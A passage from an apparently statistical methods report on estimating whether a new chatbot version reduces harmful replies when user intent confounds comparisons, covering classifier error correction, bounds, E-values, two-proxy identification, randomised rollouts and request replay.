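Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately is far better than drawing a single random sample. Of the old version's 17,900 flagged conversations, 55% are false alarms. Labelling 1,000 of them estimates that percentage to within about 3 percentage points, which is enough to estimate specificity to within 0.06 percentage points. A random sample would need about 120,000 labels for the same precision. The analyst must then weight each group by its size. In a sample of 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged conversations, about 447 of the flagged and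 2 of the unflagged would be ill-intended, so without this weighting the estimated sensitivity would be above 99%.

The analyst should also stratify the sample by version and outcome, which makes eight groups. There are only 3,480 harmful conversations, so people could label every one. The rate of ill intent is harder to estimate among unflagged harmless conversations, because under the old version it is only 0.18%. Estimating it to within a fifth of its value would take about 54,000 labels. With 5,000 labels, an analyst would expect to find nine ill-intended conversations, a count compatible with a true figure from four to seventeen. If everything else were known, those two extremes would still move the corrected ratio only to 0.47 and 0.54. If the developer has kept the underlying score, it would need fewer labels if it concentrated on the middle band of the four-band classifier, which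 contains three-quarters of the missed cases in less than a tenth of the unflagged conversations.

With all eight groups labelled, the analyst no longer needs sensitivity and specificity. The labels directly show the share of each group with ill intent, and multiplying that share by the group's size gives the count. This method doesn't assume nondifferential error and can't produce negative counts. Ghoreishi, Kurth and colleagues (2026) found both advantages useful in *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes*, where only 2.2% of people surveyed called themselves vegetarian. They also note that these shares depend on how common the category is. A developer therefore can't reuse them for the next model version.

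### When labellers can't be sure

Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth, which is harder to defend for intent than for the correctness of an answer. Disguised requests that both the labeller and the classifier mark as benign don't count as misses, so measured sensitivity is too high.

The opposite mistake can also distort the estimate, because there are so many ordinary conversations. Suppose labellers wrongly see ill intent in 0.2% of the old version's unflagged ordinary conversations. That adds about 1,960 apparent misses to the 2,000 real ones, so the estimated sensitivity is 67% instead of 80%. The corrected ratio would then be about 0.46.

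The vegetarian study has the same problem. Ghoreishi and colleagues checked people's self-descriptions against what they had eaten on up to two days, and found that the self-descriptions had a sensitivity of 32%. They acknowledge that eating no meat for two days doesn't make someone a vegetarian. Only 1.6% of self-described meat-eaters reported eating no meat, but there were so many meat-eaters that this group accounted for most of the apparent misses.

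Labellers can record a probability instead of a yes or no, and the analyst can repeat the correction, counting doubtful cases once as yes and once as no. Records of accounts that investigators have confirmed as abusive are even better, when available.

### Error rates from benchmarks

Taking error rates from a published benchmark avoids the labelling. In principle, sensitivity and specificity can carry over to traffic where ill intent is more or less common, and Lee and colleagues confirm in simulations that the correction stays unbiased when only the share of ill-intended requests changes. The correction fails when the kinds of request differ between the benchmark and live traffic. If a classifier catches 95% of blunt ill-intended requests and 50% of disguised ones, its sensitivity is about 90% on a benchmark where nine in ten ill-intended requests are blunt, and 80% on live traffic where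 two in three are blunt.

Specificity is the greater worry. Benchmarks are often small, and a few hundred harmless examples can't distinguish a specificity of 98.5% from one of 99%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects an AI judge using a specificity of 91 out of 94, measured on pairs of reviews where at least one reviewer was an AI. It then assumes the same rates hold for pairs of human reviewers, which it calls "plausible but untested". An estimate from 94 pairs may be precise enough where positives are common, but it would be too imprecise to be useful for rare intent.

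The error rates must also be measured on the same unit as the estimate they correct. For an intent flag, a false positive rate of 0.2% per message becomes about 1% per conversation if a conversation has five messages and any one can trigger the flag. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, and *Catching One in Five* (2026) both study AI judges of answers, for which the algebra is the same. *Catching One in Five* measured its judge's sensitivity for patterns of defect, but the correction required sensitivity for single turns, so it presents its corrected figures only as rough illustrations.

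Fiedler shows that correcting two models' scores with one shared set of error rates can make the comparison worse when those rates fit only one of the models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one AI judge's raw judgements put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates widened the false deficit to 33 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler shows that the correction multiplies any such mismatch by 1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1), and recommends reporting that denominator for each model, along with the difference between the two. A shared correction can mislead even when that difference is small. On mathematics questions, the models were almost equally accurate and the difference between their denominators was within sampling error, but the shared correction still gave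 Qwen a clear and false advantage.

In the running example the denominator is 0.79, so the division magnifies errors only slightly. The subtraction causes more trouble, because a small error in the false positive rate is large relative to the share with ill intent. A classifier could therefore score very well on Fiedler's first measure and still give a badly wrong correction.

### Probabilistic bias analysis

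When the error rates are uncertain, reporting a single corrected estimate gives false precision. Probabilistic bias analysis repeats the correction many times with different rates:

1. Choose a probability distribution for sensitivity and another for specificity, based on the labelled sample.
2. Draw one value from each and compute the corrected risk ratio.
3. Add random sampling error.
4. Repeat thousands of times, then report the median and the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

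Suppose sensitivity is known to be 80%, and specificity is equally likely to be anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5%. If we ignore sampling error, the corrected ratio has a median of 0.50 and a 95% range of 0.35 to 0.57. An analyst could reasonably conclude that the new version reduces harm by between two-fifths and two-thirds.

The third step should account for how the data are grouped. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples whole papers, because comparisons within a paper are related, and draws a new sensitivity and specificity for each resample. An analyst of chat logs would likewise resample users rather than single conversations.

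The correction can also be applied to individual records. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* describes using the validation sample to fit a model that predicts the true value from the imperfect classifier, drawing the model's coefficients at random, and simulating a true value for everyone in the main study. For chat logs, the model could predict intent from the full classifier score, the version and the outcome, which would keep the detail that a threshold discards.

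The shape of the chosen distribution can substantially change the corrected estimate. In *Effect of alcohol consumption on breast cancer*, the ordinary odds ratio was 1.05. Under nondifferential error, three shapes of distribution gave corrected medians between 1.82 and 2.29, but the upper end of the range varied from 3.4 to 11.8.

Some draws can produce impossible shares. If specificity in the running example were equally likely to be anything from 98% to 100%, about one draw in seven would give a negative count. Discarding such draws is common and usually reasonable, but a high proportion of them suggests that an assumption is wrong. Wood-Doughty and colleagues, whose own corrected estimates were very unstable, suggest using the correction to bound the error a classifier might introduce rather than to recover the true effect.

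### Formulas for weighting and regression

An analyst can also calculate the expected bias and subtract it. Nab and colleagues derive formulas for two common methods of adjustment, assuming that the treatment has the same effect at both levels of the confounder. They write them for a continuous outcome, but the algebra also holds for a risk difference. Let g₁ be the new version's share of ill intent among flagged conversations minus the old version's, and g₀ the same difference among unflagged ones. Then

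bias = effect of ill intent on harm × [g₁ × k + g₀ × (1 − k)]

and the two methods differ only in k, the weight on flagged conversations. Inverse probability weighting, which counts each conversation in inverse proportion to the chance of its version given the flag, uses the flagged share itself, k = P(W = 1). With a yes-or-no flag it gives the same result as standardisation. A linear regression of harm on version and flag uses

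k = P(W = 1) × v₁ / [P(W = 1) × v₁ + P(W = 0) × v₀]

where v₁ is the new version's share of flagged conversations multiplied by the old version's share of them, and v₀ is the same product for unflagged conversations. Regression therefore gives more weight to whichever group is more evenly split between the versions.

With the running example's users and classifier, g₁ is 17 percentage points and g₀ is 0.2. If ill intent raised the harm rate by 10 points under both versions, weighting would leave a bias of 58 per 100,000 and regression 57. The gap would be wider early in a rollout, when the new version might handle only 5% of conversations. Weighting would then leave 52 and regression 64. Nab and colleagues prove that the two biases always have the same sign, so you can't find the direction of the error by comparing the methods. Miles, Valeri and Coull say in *Measurement Error-Robust Causal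 Inference via Constructed Instrumental Variables* (2024) that such a regression is biased towards the crude estimate. They propose a method that needs no measured error rates.

Nab and colleagues combine their formulas with random draws in a study of two kinds of blood pressure drug, where people had reported their own weight category. In the weighted estimate, diuretics lowered systolic pressure by 3.52 more than beta blockers did. Drawing sensitivity and specificity from between 90% and 98% gave an average bias of −0.31, too small to change the conclusion. Their formulas don't fit the running example exactly, because a version that halves every harm rate has a much larger absolute effect on ill-intended users than on others.

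### When the nondifferential assumption is wrong

Drawing error rates at random does not protect against a wrong assumption about how the errors arise. Johnson, Flanders and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Potential sensitivity of bias analysis results to incorrect assumptions*, using errors in the exposure, where the same algebra applies. In one simulation, the true odds ratio was 1.00, and exposure was classified with 95% sensitivity and specificity in people with the disease and 90% in those without. The uncorrected odds ratio was 0.75. Correcting it as if the errors were nondifferential gave 0.56, with a 95% range of 0.19 to 0.69 that excluded the true value. With every wrong assumption they tried, the median corrected estimate was further off than the uncorrected one.

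Johnson and colleagues then used survey data on 8,123 women whose weight had been both self-reported and measured. The odds ratio between obesity and diabetes was 6.06 using measured weight and 5.53 using self-reports, so self-reports understated it by 9%. Corrections based on wrong assumptions overstated the odds ratio by 26% to 55%. In the vegetarian study, the odds ratio for low bone density was 1.11 before correction. A nondifferential analysis raised it to 2.16, with a range that excluded 1. An analysis that let the error rates depend on the outcome gave 1.33, with 1 well inside the range.

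The same thing happens when a classifier's errors depend on the model version. In the earlier case where specificity fell to 97% under the new version, the uncorrected ratio was 0.48, which was close to the truth by luck. Correcting it with a specificity of 99% for both versions gives 0.30, because the analyst mistakes the extra false alarms for ill-intended users whom the new version handled safely.

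Errors that depend on the output are sometimes easier to detect. In the extreme case where both models refuse everything the classifier catches, the classifier flags only 0.5% of the old version's harmful conversations. That is below its 1% false positive rate, so the correction gives a negative count. In the milder case, where flagged ill-intended requests to the old version succeed 2% of the time and unflagged ones 18%, the correction gives no impossible counts, but it moves the ratio only from 0.74 to 0.70, when the true ratio is 0.50. Error rates measured separately for harmful and harmless conversations would recover 0.50, because the classifier catches 10% of the old version's ill-intended requests that led to harm and 54% of those that didn't.

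A developer that can't label all eight groups should therefore prioritize the harmful conversations, flagged and unflagged, under both versions. These conversations are few, and their labels show whether the error depends on the output. If no other labels are available, Johnson and colleagues recommend reporting corrected estimates under several assumptions about the error, since the data may not show which assumption is right.

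## Bounds and second measurements of intent

A developer without reliable error rates can't correct the flag's mistakes, but it can still find a range that contains the true effect. Liu and Ghassami show why the data can't determine a single number, using two invented populations that produce identical data. In both, the crude effect is +14 percentage points and the adjusted effect is +7.6. The true effect is −10 points in the population where the confounder is recorded correctly 80% of the time, and +3 in the one where it is recorded correctly 90% of the time. Both true values are below the adjusted estimate, as the partial control result requires, but an analyst can't tell from the data whether the treatment raises or lowers the outcome.

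### The bounding factor

In the running example, the partial control result puts the true risk ratio at 0.63 or less. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derive a limit on the other side from two ratios. The intent ratio is the share of ill intent among the new version's users divided by the share among the old version's, here 2% / 1% = 2. The harm ratio is the harm rate for ill-intended users divided by the rate for everyone else, here 10% / 0.1% = 100. (If the harm ratio differs between versions, the analyst takes the larger one.) Then

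bounding factor = intent ratio × harm ratio / (intent ratio + harm ratio − 1) = 200 / 101 = 1.98

true risk ratio ≥ crude risk ratio / bounding factor = 0.75 / 1.98 = 0.38

The true ratio therefore lies between 0.38 and 0.63, so the new version reduces harm by 37% to 62%. With a million logged conversations per version, sampling error widens the ratio's range to about 0.35 to 0.68.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the versions behave identically and a share p of the old version's users have ill intent, against 2p of the new version's. The crude ratio would then be

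(1 + 99 × 2p) / (1 + 99 × p)

which grows with p. But p can't exceed 50%, because 2p can't exceed 100%, and at that point the expression equals 1.98. The bounding factor thus allows for an extreme case in which everyone using the new version has ill intent. An analyst who can rule that out gets a better limit. If ill intent makes up at most 4% of the new version's conversations, the factor falls to 1.66 and the lower limit rises to 0.45.

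The bounding factor never exceeds either ratio. When the harm ratio is large, the factor nearly equals the intent ratio, so the exact harm ratio hardly matters. The next table gives the lower limit on the true risk ratio for a crude ratio of 0.75.

| Intent ratio | Harm ratio 20 | Harm ratio 100 | Harm ratio unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **2** | 0.39 | **0.38** | 0.37 |
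| 3 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Ding and VanderWeele's upper limit is the crude ratio multiplied by a bounding factor. The intent ratio in this factor is reversed, so it measures the group most over-represented among the old version's users. In the running example, that group is the people without ill intent, and their ratio is 99% / 98% = 1.01. The upper limit is 0.76, which the partial control result lowers to 0.63. An analyst who didn't know which version ill-intended users favoured would have to allow for an intent ratio of 2 in both directions, giving a range of 0.38 to 1.48. Knowing the direction of the shift in users is therefore more useful than a precise estimate of its size.

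The reverse case, where the new version looks better because fewer of its users have ill intent, matters more for safety. In the earlier example, where adjustment raised the ratio from 0.75 to 0.90, the partial control result gave only a lower limit. If ill intent is half as common under the new version, the bounding factor adds an upper limit of 1.48, so the developer can't rule out that the new version raises harm by as much as 48%.

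The bounding factor works for any confounder, including intent with several categories. The intent ratio is then the largest ratio between the two versions in any category's share of users, and the harm ratio compares the most and least dangerous categories. In the earlier example with security testers, where the partial control result fails, testers are three times as common under the old version and malicious users are twice as common under the new one. The resulting range of 0.27 to 1.57 contains the true value of 0.50 but doesn't show which version is safer.

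The formula also applies separately to flagged and unflagged conversations, which can help a developer that has labelled only a sample of flagged ones. In the running example, such labels would show ill intent in 45% of the old version's flagged conversations and 62% of the new version's, an intent ratio of 1.39. Dividing the flagged risk ratio of 0.69 by the resulting factor gives a lower limit of 0.50. The unflagged risk ratio of 0.59 is an upper limit for unflagged conversations. If the new version changes harm by the same proportion in both groups, the true ratio must lie between 0.50 and 0.59. This strong assumption would fail if the new version had mainly improved at refusing obviously harmful requests.

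*Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) presents a method for yes-or-no outcomes that needs one fewer parameter than Ding and VanderWeele's and gave tighter bounds in some experiments.

### The E-value

Ding and VanderWeele also ask how strong confounding must be to explain a result completely. If the two ratios are equal, each must be at least

crude risk ratio + √(crude risk ratio × (crude risk ratio − 1))

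VanderWeele and Ding named the E-value in 2017, and many medical papers now report it. To calculate it from a crude ratio below 1, the analyst first inverts the ratio.

In OpenAI's figures, the rate of hateful output was 2.19 times as high for GPT-5.4 as for GPT-5.2, which gives an E-value of 3.8. If the versions were equally safe, at least one of the two ratios would have to be 3.8 or more.

The E-value treats the two ratios as equal, but for chatbots they are probably far apart, so the result may be less robust than it sounds. Suppose ill-intended users draw hateful output 100 times as often as others and make up 1% of the old version's users. An intent ratio of 3.4 would then explain the whole increase. If other users never drew hateful output, a ratio of 2.2 would be enough. A small group of users could plausibly double or triple within a few months.

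The E-value also does not reflect the direction of the confounding. In the running example it is 2.0, which is how strong confounding would have to be to make an ineffective new version look this much safer. The actual confounding makes the new version look more dangerous, so the number is irrelevant. The E-value also does not account for chance or for the outcome grader's mistakes, although an analyst can address chance by calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1.

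### Choosing the two ratios

Ding and VanderWeele explain that "without assumptions" applies to statements about what confounding would have to look like to explain a result. Choosing particular values for the ratios is itself an assumption. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) relays the usual advice to choose values that subject experts find plausible, and says that this works best when researchers know of a confounder but couldn't measure it. Intent fits that description, and a developer can draw on more than expert opinion when choosing these values.

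The flag gives a minimum for the intent ratio. In the running example, the flagged share of conversations is 1.44 times as high under the new version as under the old. False alarms affect both versions about equally and pull this ratio towards 1, so a stricter threshold gives a better estimate. With the earlier four-band score, the ratio in the highest band is 1.92, close to the true 2. Both figures rely on the classifier making the same errors for each version.

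The log limits the maximum intent ratio much less tightly than the minimum. The highest false positive rate consistent with the log, 1.71%, implies a ratio of about 11. To narrow the range, the developer needs other evidence, such as the share of each version's traffic that comes from accounts investigators have confirmed as abusive. That evidence depends on the quality of the investigations, which may catch a larger share of the abuse on one version than on the other.

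The harm ratio is the easier of the two. Flagged conversations get harmful replies 38 times as often as unflagged ones under the old version and 44 times as often under the new. If the classifier's errors are nondifferential, the true harm ratio must be higher than these figures. An analyst who can't set a maximum for it can leave it unlimited, which lowers the bound in the running example only from 0.38 to 0.37.

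### Bounds from other assumptions

The general method, partial identification, finds every value of the effect that fits both the data and a stated set of assumptions. With no assumptions, the range for a yes-or-no outcome is always 100 percentage points wide. In the running example, it extends from −50,025 to +49,975 per 100,000, while the true risk difference is −124. Three papers from 2026 narrow such ranges in different ways.

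Liu and Ghassami use the flag but put no limits on its error rates. They assume that the errors are nondifferential, that intent is the only remaining confounder, and that the flag has at least as many levels as intent. They also need a "bridge function", which assigns one nonnegative number to flagged conversations and another to unflagged ones. For each intent, these numbers must average to the harm rate. Under these conditions, a difference between the versions' users can't change the harm rate by a larger factor than it changes the flagged or unflagged share.

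In the running example, this gives a risk ratio between 0.52 and 0.75, which wrongly excludes the true value of 0.50. The condition fails because the bridge function for unflagged conversations is slightly negative. It holds only if the harm ratio, here 100, is no larger than the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 80. With a specificity of 99.5%, the condition would hold and the range would be 0.46 to 0.75, which includes the true value. For harms that ordinary users almost never encounter, the harm ratio is so large that hardly any classifier would meet the condition. An analyst also needs some idea of the error rates to check the condition, although the method was meant to avoid that need.

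Liu and Ghassami derive another set of bounds from a similar function for the choice of version. In the running example this function is positive, which implies that each unobserved harm rate lies between the rates for unflagged and flagged conversations. The new version's users would therefore have had a harm rate between 0.12% and 4.5% with the old version, and the risk difference is between −2,250 and +1,475 per 100,000. They recommend adopting a treatment only when even the unfavourable end of the range is a benefit. By that rule, the developer would keep the old version, although the new one halves harm.

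*A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (Duarte, 2026) instead limits the share of the population that is confounded. The analyst sets a maximum share, allows any amount of confounding within it, and assumes none in the rest of the population. An earlier method by Bonvini and Kennedy also required membership of the confounded part to be unrelated to the treatment and the outcome. Duarte removes that requirement, which would be false when the confounder is ill intent.

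Duarte reanalyses a survey study of 13,229 respondents on education and the 2016 Brexit vote. Respondents with an undergraduate degree were 10.3 percentage points less likely to support leaving the European Union than those whose education ended at A-level, the English school-leaving exam. The sign of the effect becomes uncertain once 6.5% of the population may be confounded.

Comparisons of rare harms are far more fragile by this measure. In the running example's crude comparison, the sign becomes uncertain once 0.025% of conversations (500 out of two million) may be confounded. There are only 3,480 harmful replies in total, so a few hundred conversations can change which version looks worse. The example satisfies Duarte's assumption at 1.5%, the share with ill intent, because everyone else is alike under both versions. At that level, the risk difference could be anything from about −1,600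 to +1,500 per 100,000. This range is wider than the 0.38 to 0.63 bracket mostly because Duarte's method doesn't use the flag or the direction in which ill intent works.

Jun and Zincenko (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*, do not need to measure the confounder. They assume that people belong to an unknown but finite number of hidden types, that every type occurs in both treatment groups, that type is the only confounder, and that outcomes within a type follow a bell curve. The shape of the outcome distribution can then be used to work out how many distinct averages each treatment group contains, but not which averages in the two groups belong to the same type.

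In the worked example, each group contains two different averages, so there could be two, three or four types. The true effect is 1.33. If there were two types, the effect would have to be 1 or 1.33, depending on how the averages pair up. With three or four, it could be almost anything between 0.67 and 1.67. If the analyst assumes that there are two types and that the treatment never changes the types' ranking, the method gives exactly 1, which is wrong because the example has three types.

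Jun and Zincenko also apply the method to a job-training experiment. Ordinary regression gives an effect on log earnings of 0.07, while assuming two types gives 0.28 or 0.56. The experiment assigned training at random, so the regression estimate should be roughly right, apart from any bias from leaving out people with no earnings. The gap between the estimates is therefore a reason to doubt the two-type assumption.

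This method doesn't work with a yes-or-no harm label. If 1% of users have a harm rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of 0.1%, the log gives only the overall rate of 0.199%, which countless other mixtures would also produce. It might work with a count, such as the number of harmful replies each user receives in a month, since Jun and Zincenko extend the method to other distributions, including Poisson mixtures.

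### Identification from two proxies

A separate measurement of intent can turn a range into a single estimate. Kuroki and Pearl published conditions for this in 2014, and Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen developed the approach further in 2018. It now goes by the name proximal causal inference, and its imperfect measurements are called proxies. Suppose the analyst has the usual intent flag (W), based on the current opening message, and a history flag (Z), based on something the same user wrote earlier. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, set out the conditions, which for chat logs are:

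- given intent, the two flags are independent of each other;
- given intent, the intent flag is independent of the model version;
- given intent and version, the history flag is independent of whether the reply is harmful;
- both flags carry enough information about intent.

With yes-or-no variables, the last condition means that the history flag must change the chance of an intent flag under each version. This is a rank condition because it ensures that a certain matrix has an inverse. Zhang and Lee point out that these methods fail if the confounder has more levels than the proxy. Two yes-or-no flags therefore can't separate three groups: ordinary users, security testers and criminals.

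Suppose the history flag in the running example has 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The analyst doesn't know these rates, or those of the intent flag, and sees only the following figures.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a history flag | 55,500 | 61,000 |
| Share with an intent flag | 9.54% | 16.54% |
| Share with a harmful reply | 1.170% | 1.024% |
| Conversations without a history flag | 944,500 | 939,000 |
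| Share with an intent flag | 1.33% | 1.67% |
| Share with a harmful reply | 0.142% | 0.092% |

For the old version, the analyst looks for two numbers, h₁ and h₀, that satisfy

1.170% = 9.54% × h₁ + 90.46% × h₀

0.142% = 1.33% × h₁ + 98.67% × h₀

The four percentages on the right form the matrix that must have an inverse. The solution is h₁ = 12.5% and h₀ = −0.025%. These are the values of the bridge function, and a negative value is not a problem here. Weighting h₁ and h₀ by the overall shares of flagged and unflagged conversations (2.185% and 97.815%) gives a harm rate of 248 per 100,000. The same steps for the new version give 124, so the risk ratio is exactly 0.50.

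The method works because, once we know a user's intent and the version, the history flag doesn't help predict either the intent flag or the reply. Conversations with and without a history flag differ only in the share with ill intent. The analyst compares the difference in harm between these groups with the difference in how often the intent flag is set, and learns how harm and the intent flag are related through intent.

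The equations never use the harm rate among flagged conversations, so the intent flag's errors can depend on the output. Most of the other methods fail when they do. In the earlier extreme case, where the classifier flags only the explicit requests that both versions refuse, ordinary adjustment gives 0.75, while using two proxies would give 0.50, provided the history flag meets its conditions.

This makes the estimate less precise. With a million conversations per version, the 95% interval in the running example would be about 0.46 to 0.54. With 10,000 per version, the old version would have only six or seven harmful replies among conversations with a history flag, so the estimate would be nearly useless.

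### Two texts and two models

Chen and colleagues designed their method for cases where nobody can label the confounder. They take two separate pieces of text about each person, both written before the treatment, and give each to a different language model. Each model judges whether the person has the confounding characteristic, without any training examples ("zero-shot"). The two judgments serve as the proxies.

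The first test of the design used fully simulated data with a true effect of 1.30, and simple trained or rule-based classifiers instead of language models.

| Setup | Estimated effect | Odds ratio between proxies (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Two texts, one classifier | 1.304 | 1.35 to 1.42 |
| Two texts, two classifiers | 1.343 | 1.82 to 1.94 |
| One text, two classifiers | 1.407 | 7.9 to 8.4 |
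| One text, one classifier | 1.430 | about 10¹⁶ |

The confidence intervals contained the true effect only when the proxies came from two texts.

Chen and colleagues use the odds ratio between the proxies, shown in the last column, as a diagnostic. If it is close to 1, at least one of the proxies probably carries no information about the confounder. If it is very high, the proxies probably share something besides the confounder. Chen and colleagues stop the analysis unless the whole confidence interval lies between 1 and a maximum chosen by the analyst, which they set at 2.

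They then used real hospital notes, with a recorded diagnosis as the hidden confounder and a simulated treatment and outcome. Two language models, FLAN-T5 XXL and OLMo-7B-Instruct, each read a different kind of note. Two pairings passed the diagnostic and gave estimates with little bias: heart scans with radiology notes for coronary artery disease, and heart scans with nursing notes for heart failure. Ordinary adjustment using one model's answers gave large biases throughout. Using FLAN-T5 for both kinds of note was worse than using two models, perhaps because it tended to give similar answers whatever the note said.

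Radiology and nursing notes failed the diagnostic for coronary artery disease. Some patients had other illnesses, such as lung cancer, that influenced both types of notes. For high blood pressure, heart scans paired with nursing notes failed because the models were right only about half the time.

The maximum of 2 wouldn't suit an intent classifier. In the running example, the two flags meet every condition, yet the odds ratio between them is about 8 under the old version and 12 under the new. Accurate proxies for a rare characteristic are bound to be strongly associated. Chen and colleagues let the analyst choose the maximum, and the analyst could calculate the expected odds ratio from plausible error rates. But this again requires some knowledge of those rates.

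### Why one message is not enough

Chen and colleagues prove that running two classifiers on the same message breaks the first condition. A novelist's murder scene may mislead both classifiers, so their errors remain related even among users with the same intent. If the two classifiers always agree, the two-proxy calculation returns the ordinary adjusted estimate, 0.63 in the running example. If the second classifier repeats the first one's answer for a random half of messages and otherwise errs independently at the same rates, the result is 0.59. Using different model architectures or prompts may reduce the shared errors, but it can't remove those caused by the text itself.

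Chen and colleagues assume that their texts only record a patient's condition and don't affect the outcome. A chat request, however, directly causes the reply, so a history flag computed from the current message would also break the third condition.

### A user's earlier conversation as the second text

Chen and colleagues suggest that different social media posts by the same person could serve as the two texts. The closest equivalent in a chat log is an earlier conversation. The model normally answers the current request without seeing that conversation, which avoids the most obvious problem, that the earlier text could directly affect the reply. If the model has a memory of past conversations, the analyst would need conversations with memory turned off.

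Lasting habits are harder to deal with. In the extreme case above, half of the ill-intended users disguise their requests. If each user decides separately in each conversation whether to do so, the two-proxy estimate is 0.50. But if the same people always disguise their requests, and the history flag misses them too, the estimate is 0.77, slightly worse than the crude estimate of 0.75. Skill at disguise would then affect both flags and the reply, and it seems more like a lasting trait than a choice made in each conversation. Language, profession and technical knowledge could have similar effects, although the analyst can adjust for some of these.

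The earlier conversation should date from before the new version's launch, when everyone was using the old one, because people adapt their phrasing to the model they use. It should also be recent enough to reflect the user's present intent. Someone who asked for recipes in March may want malware in June, and a history flag that is only weakly related to current intent makes the estimate very imprecise.

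The method also leaves out users without a history, so the result would apply only to returning users. That group may include few of the people the developer is most worried about, because someone planning serious misuse may open a new account. If the developer deletes conversations after 30 days, even fewer users will have a history.

A signal that isn't text might be a better choice for the history flag, such as whether an account was opened with a disposable email address, which a developer might know. The history flag has to be related to ill intent and, given that intent and the version, unrelated to both the intent flag's errors and the harmfulness of the reply. It doesn't have to be accurate, so the signal could be used even though many harmless people have disposable addresses. An email address has no obvious influence on how a request is worded, though experienced abusers may be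 more likely both to use a disposable address and to know which wording works.

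## Replaying requests and randomising versions

All the methods so far work with logs in which users' intentions influenced which version they got. A developer that controls the release can avoid most of this problem by assigning users to versions at random. It can also give the same logged requests to both versions and compare the replies.

### Assigning versions at random

Random assignment removes the arrow from intent (U) to version (A). In the running example, about 1.5% of each version's conversations would then involve ill intent, and the crude harm rates would be 248 per 100,000 for the old version and 124 for the new. The crude risk ratio would equal the true ratio of 0.50, so the analyst wouldn't need an intent flag. Randomisation also balances confounders that nobody has thought of. It doesn't correct the bias from an outcome grader that makes different errors on the two versions'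 replies.

A staged release counts as an experiment only if the users who get the new version first are chosen at random, so giving a new model to Pro subscribers before everyone else doesn't qualify. Both versions must also run at the same time. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (2018) explains that different types of people used its Amazon Alexa chatbot at different hours, on different weekdays and during holiday seasons, so the developers tested all their policies for choosing replies simultaneously.

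An analyst shouldn't pool data from different stages of a release if the new version's share of traffic grows between them. If that share is 5% in the first week and 50% in the third, the new version's conversations come disproportionately from the third week, when users may have wanted different things. Comparing the versions within each week avoids this problem. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes experiments that each draw a new random sample of users, and it does not directly compare the final model with the baseline from the first phase.

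### Users, conversations or messages

The Copilot experiments assign each user to one version. Li, Jamkhande and colleagues (2022), in *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments*, write that a user's assignment must stay the same when the user returns or the experiment enrols more people. This requires a stable identifier. An advertising experiment in *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026) randomised people by identifier where one was available, and randomised individual requests for people who had opted out of tracking. The operator of a chatbot that works without an account faces the same choice, and if it randomises by request, people without accounts might see both versions.

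A developer can also randomly assign each conversation to a version. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) does this with software agents, so the same person can try several variants. A reopened conversation keeps its original variant. Randomising this way makes the groups more alike, but experience with one version can affect how people use the other. Someone who learns a successful jailbreak from the old version may try it on the new one. The Alexa developers discarded ratings from returning users because of this carry-over.

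Randomising single messages makes carry-over worse, since one version may continue a conversation that the other began. But it gives an unconfounded estimate of the effect on the next reply, with the conversation so far held fixed.

Even when the developer randomises users, the version can change how much they use the product. Suppose 1% of users in each group have ill intent, and everyone has one conversation except ill-intended users on the new version, who have two because they find it more capable. The new version halves the harm rate for every kind of request, but the ratio of harm rates per conversation is about 0.74. Counting harmful replies per assigned user gives 0.75, which is a valid estimate of the version's total effect, including the extra use. To recover the ratio of 0.50 for each kind of request, the analyst can compare only each user's first conversation after assignment.

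Some users will switch versions if the product allows it. The analyst should then compare conversations by the assigned version, not the version that answered, as with users who override a router. This understates the model's effect but prevents confounding by intent.

Users in different groups can also influence one another, for example by sharing jailbreaks online. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) proposes testing for this with a series of experiments that give the new version to a growing share of users. If the estimated effect changes with that share by more than chance would explain, users may be affecting each other. With a chatbot, the estimate could also change because the kinds of request changed between experiments.

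### Sample sizes for rare harms

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rare harm rates, p₀ and p₁, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

7.85 × (p₀ + p₁) / (p₁ − p₀)²

independent conversations. The middle two rows of the table use the rates that Williams and colleagues reported for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

| Harm | Old rate per 100,000 | New rate per 100,000 | Conversations needed per version |
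|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 248 | 124 | 19,000 |
| Hateful output | 17.8 | 39.0 | 99,000 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 3.7 | 4 million |
| One in a million, halved | 0.1 | 0.05 | 47 million |

A large chatbot company could collect any of these samples, but a small one could not collect the last two. Exposing a smaller share of people to the new version increases the total sample needed. With 5% of conversations on the new version, the running example would need 140,000 conversations instead of 38,000, with 7,000 on the new version and 133,000 on the old. A developer worried about the new version might accept the larger sample to limit how many people are exposed to it.

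Conversations from the same user aren't independent, because a few people with ill intent receive many of the harmful replies. If each user in the running example has 20 conversations, all with the same intent, the experiment needs about 36,000 conversations per version instead of 19,000. An analyst who ignores this will report confidence intervals that are too narrow. The Copilot experiments don't have this problem for most metrics, because each user's results are added up before the groups are compared.

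### How deployment simulation works

Replay needs no experiment on users, and a developer can do it before release. OpenAI published its method, deployment simulation, in June 2026. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Sample user messages uniformly from the old version's recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete everything after it.
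2. Have the new model write the next reply in an environment that resembles the live product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
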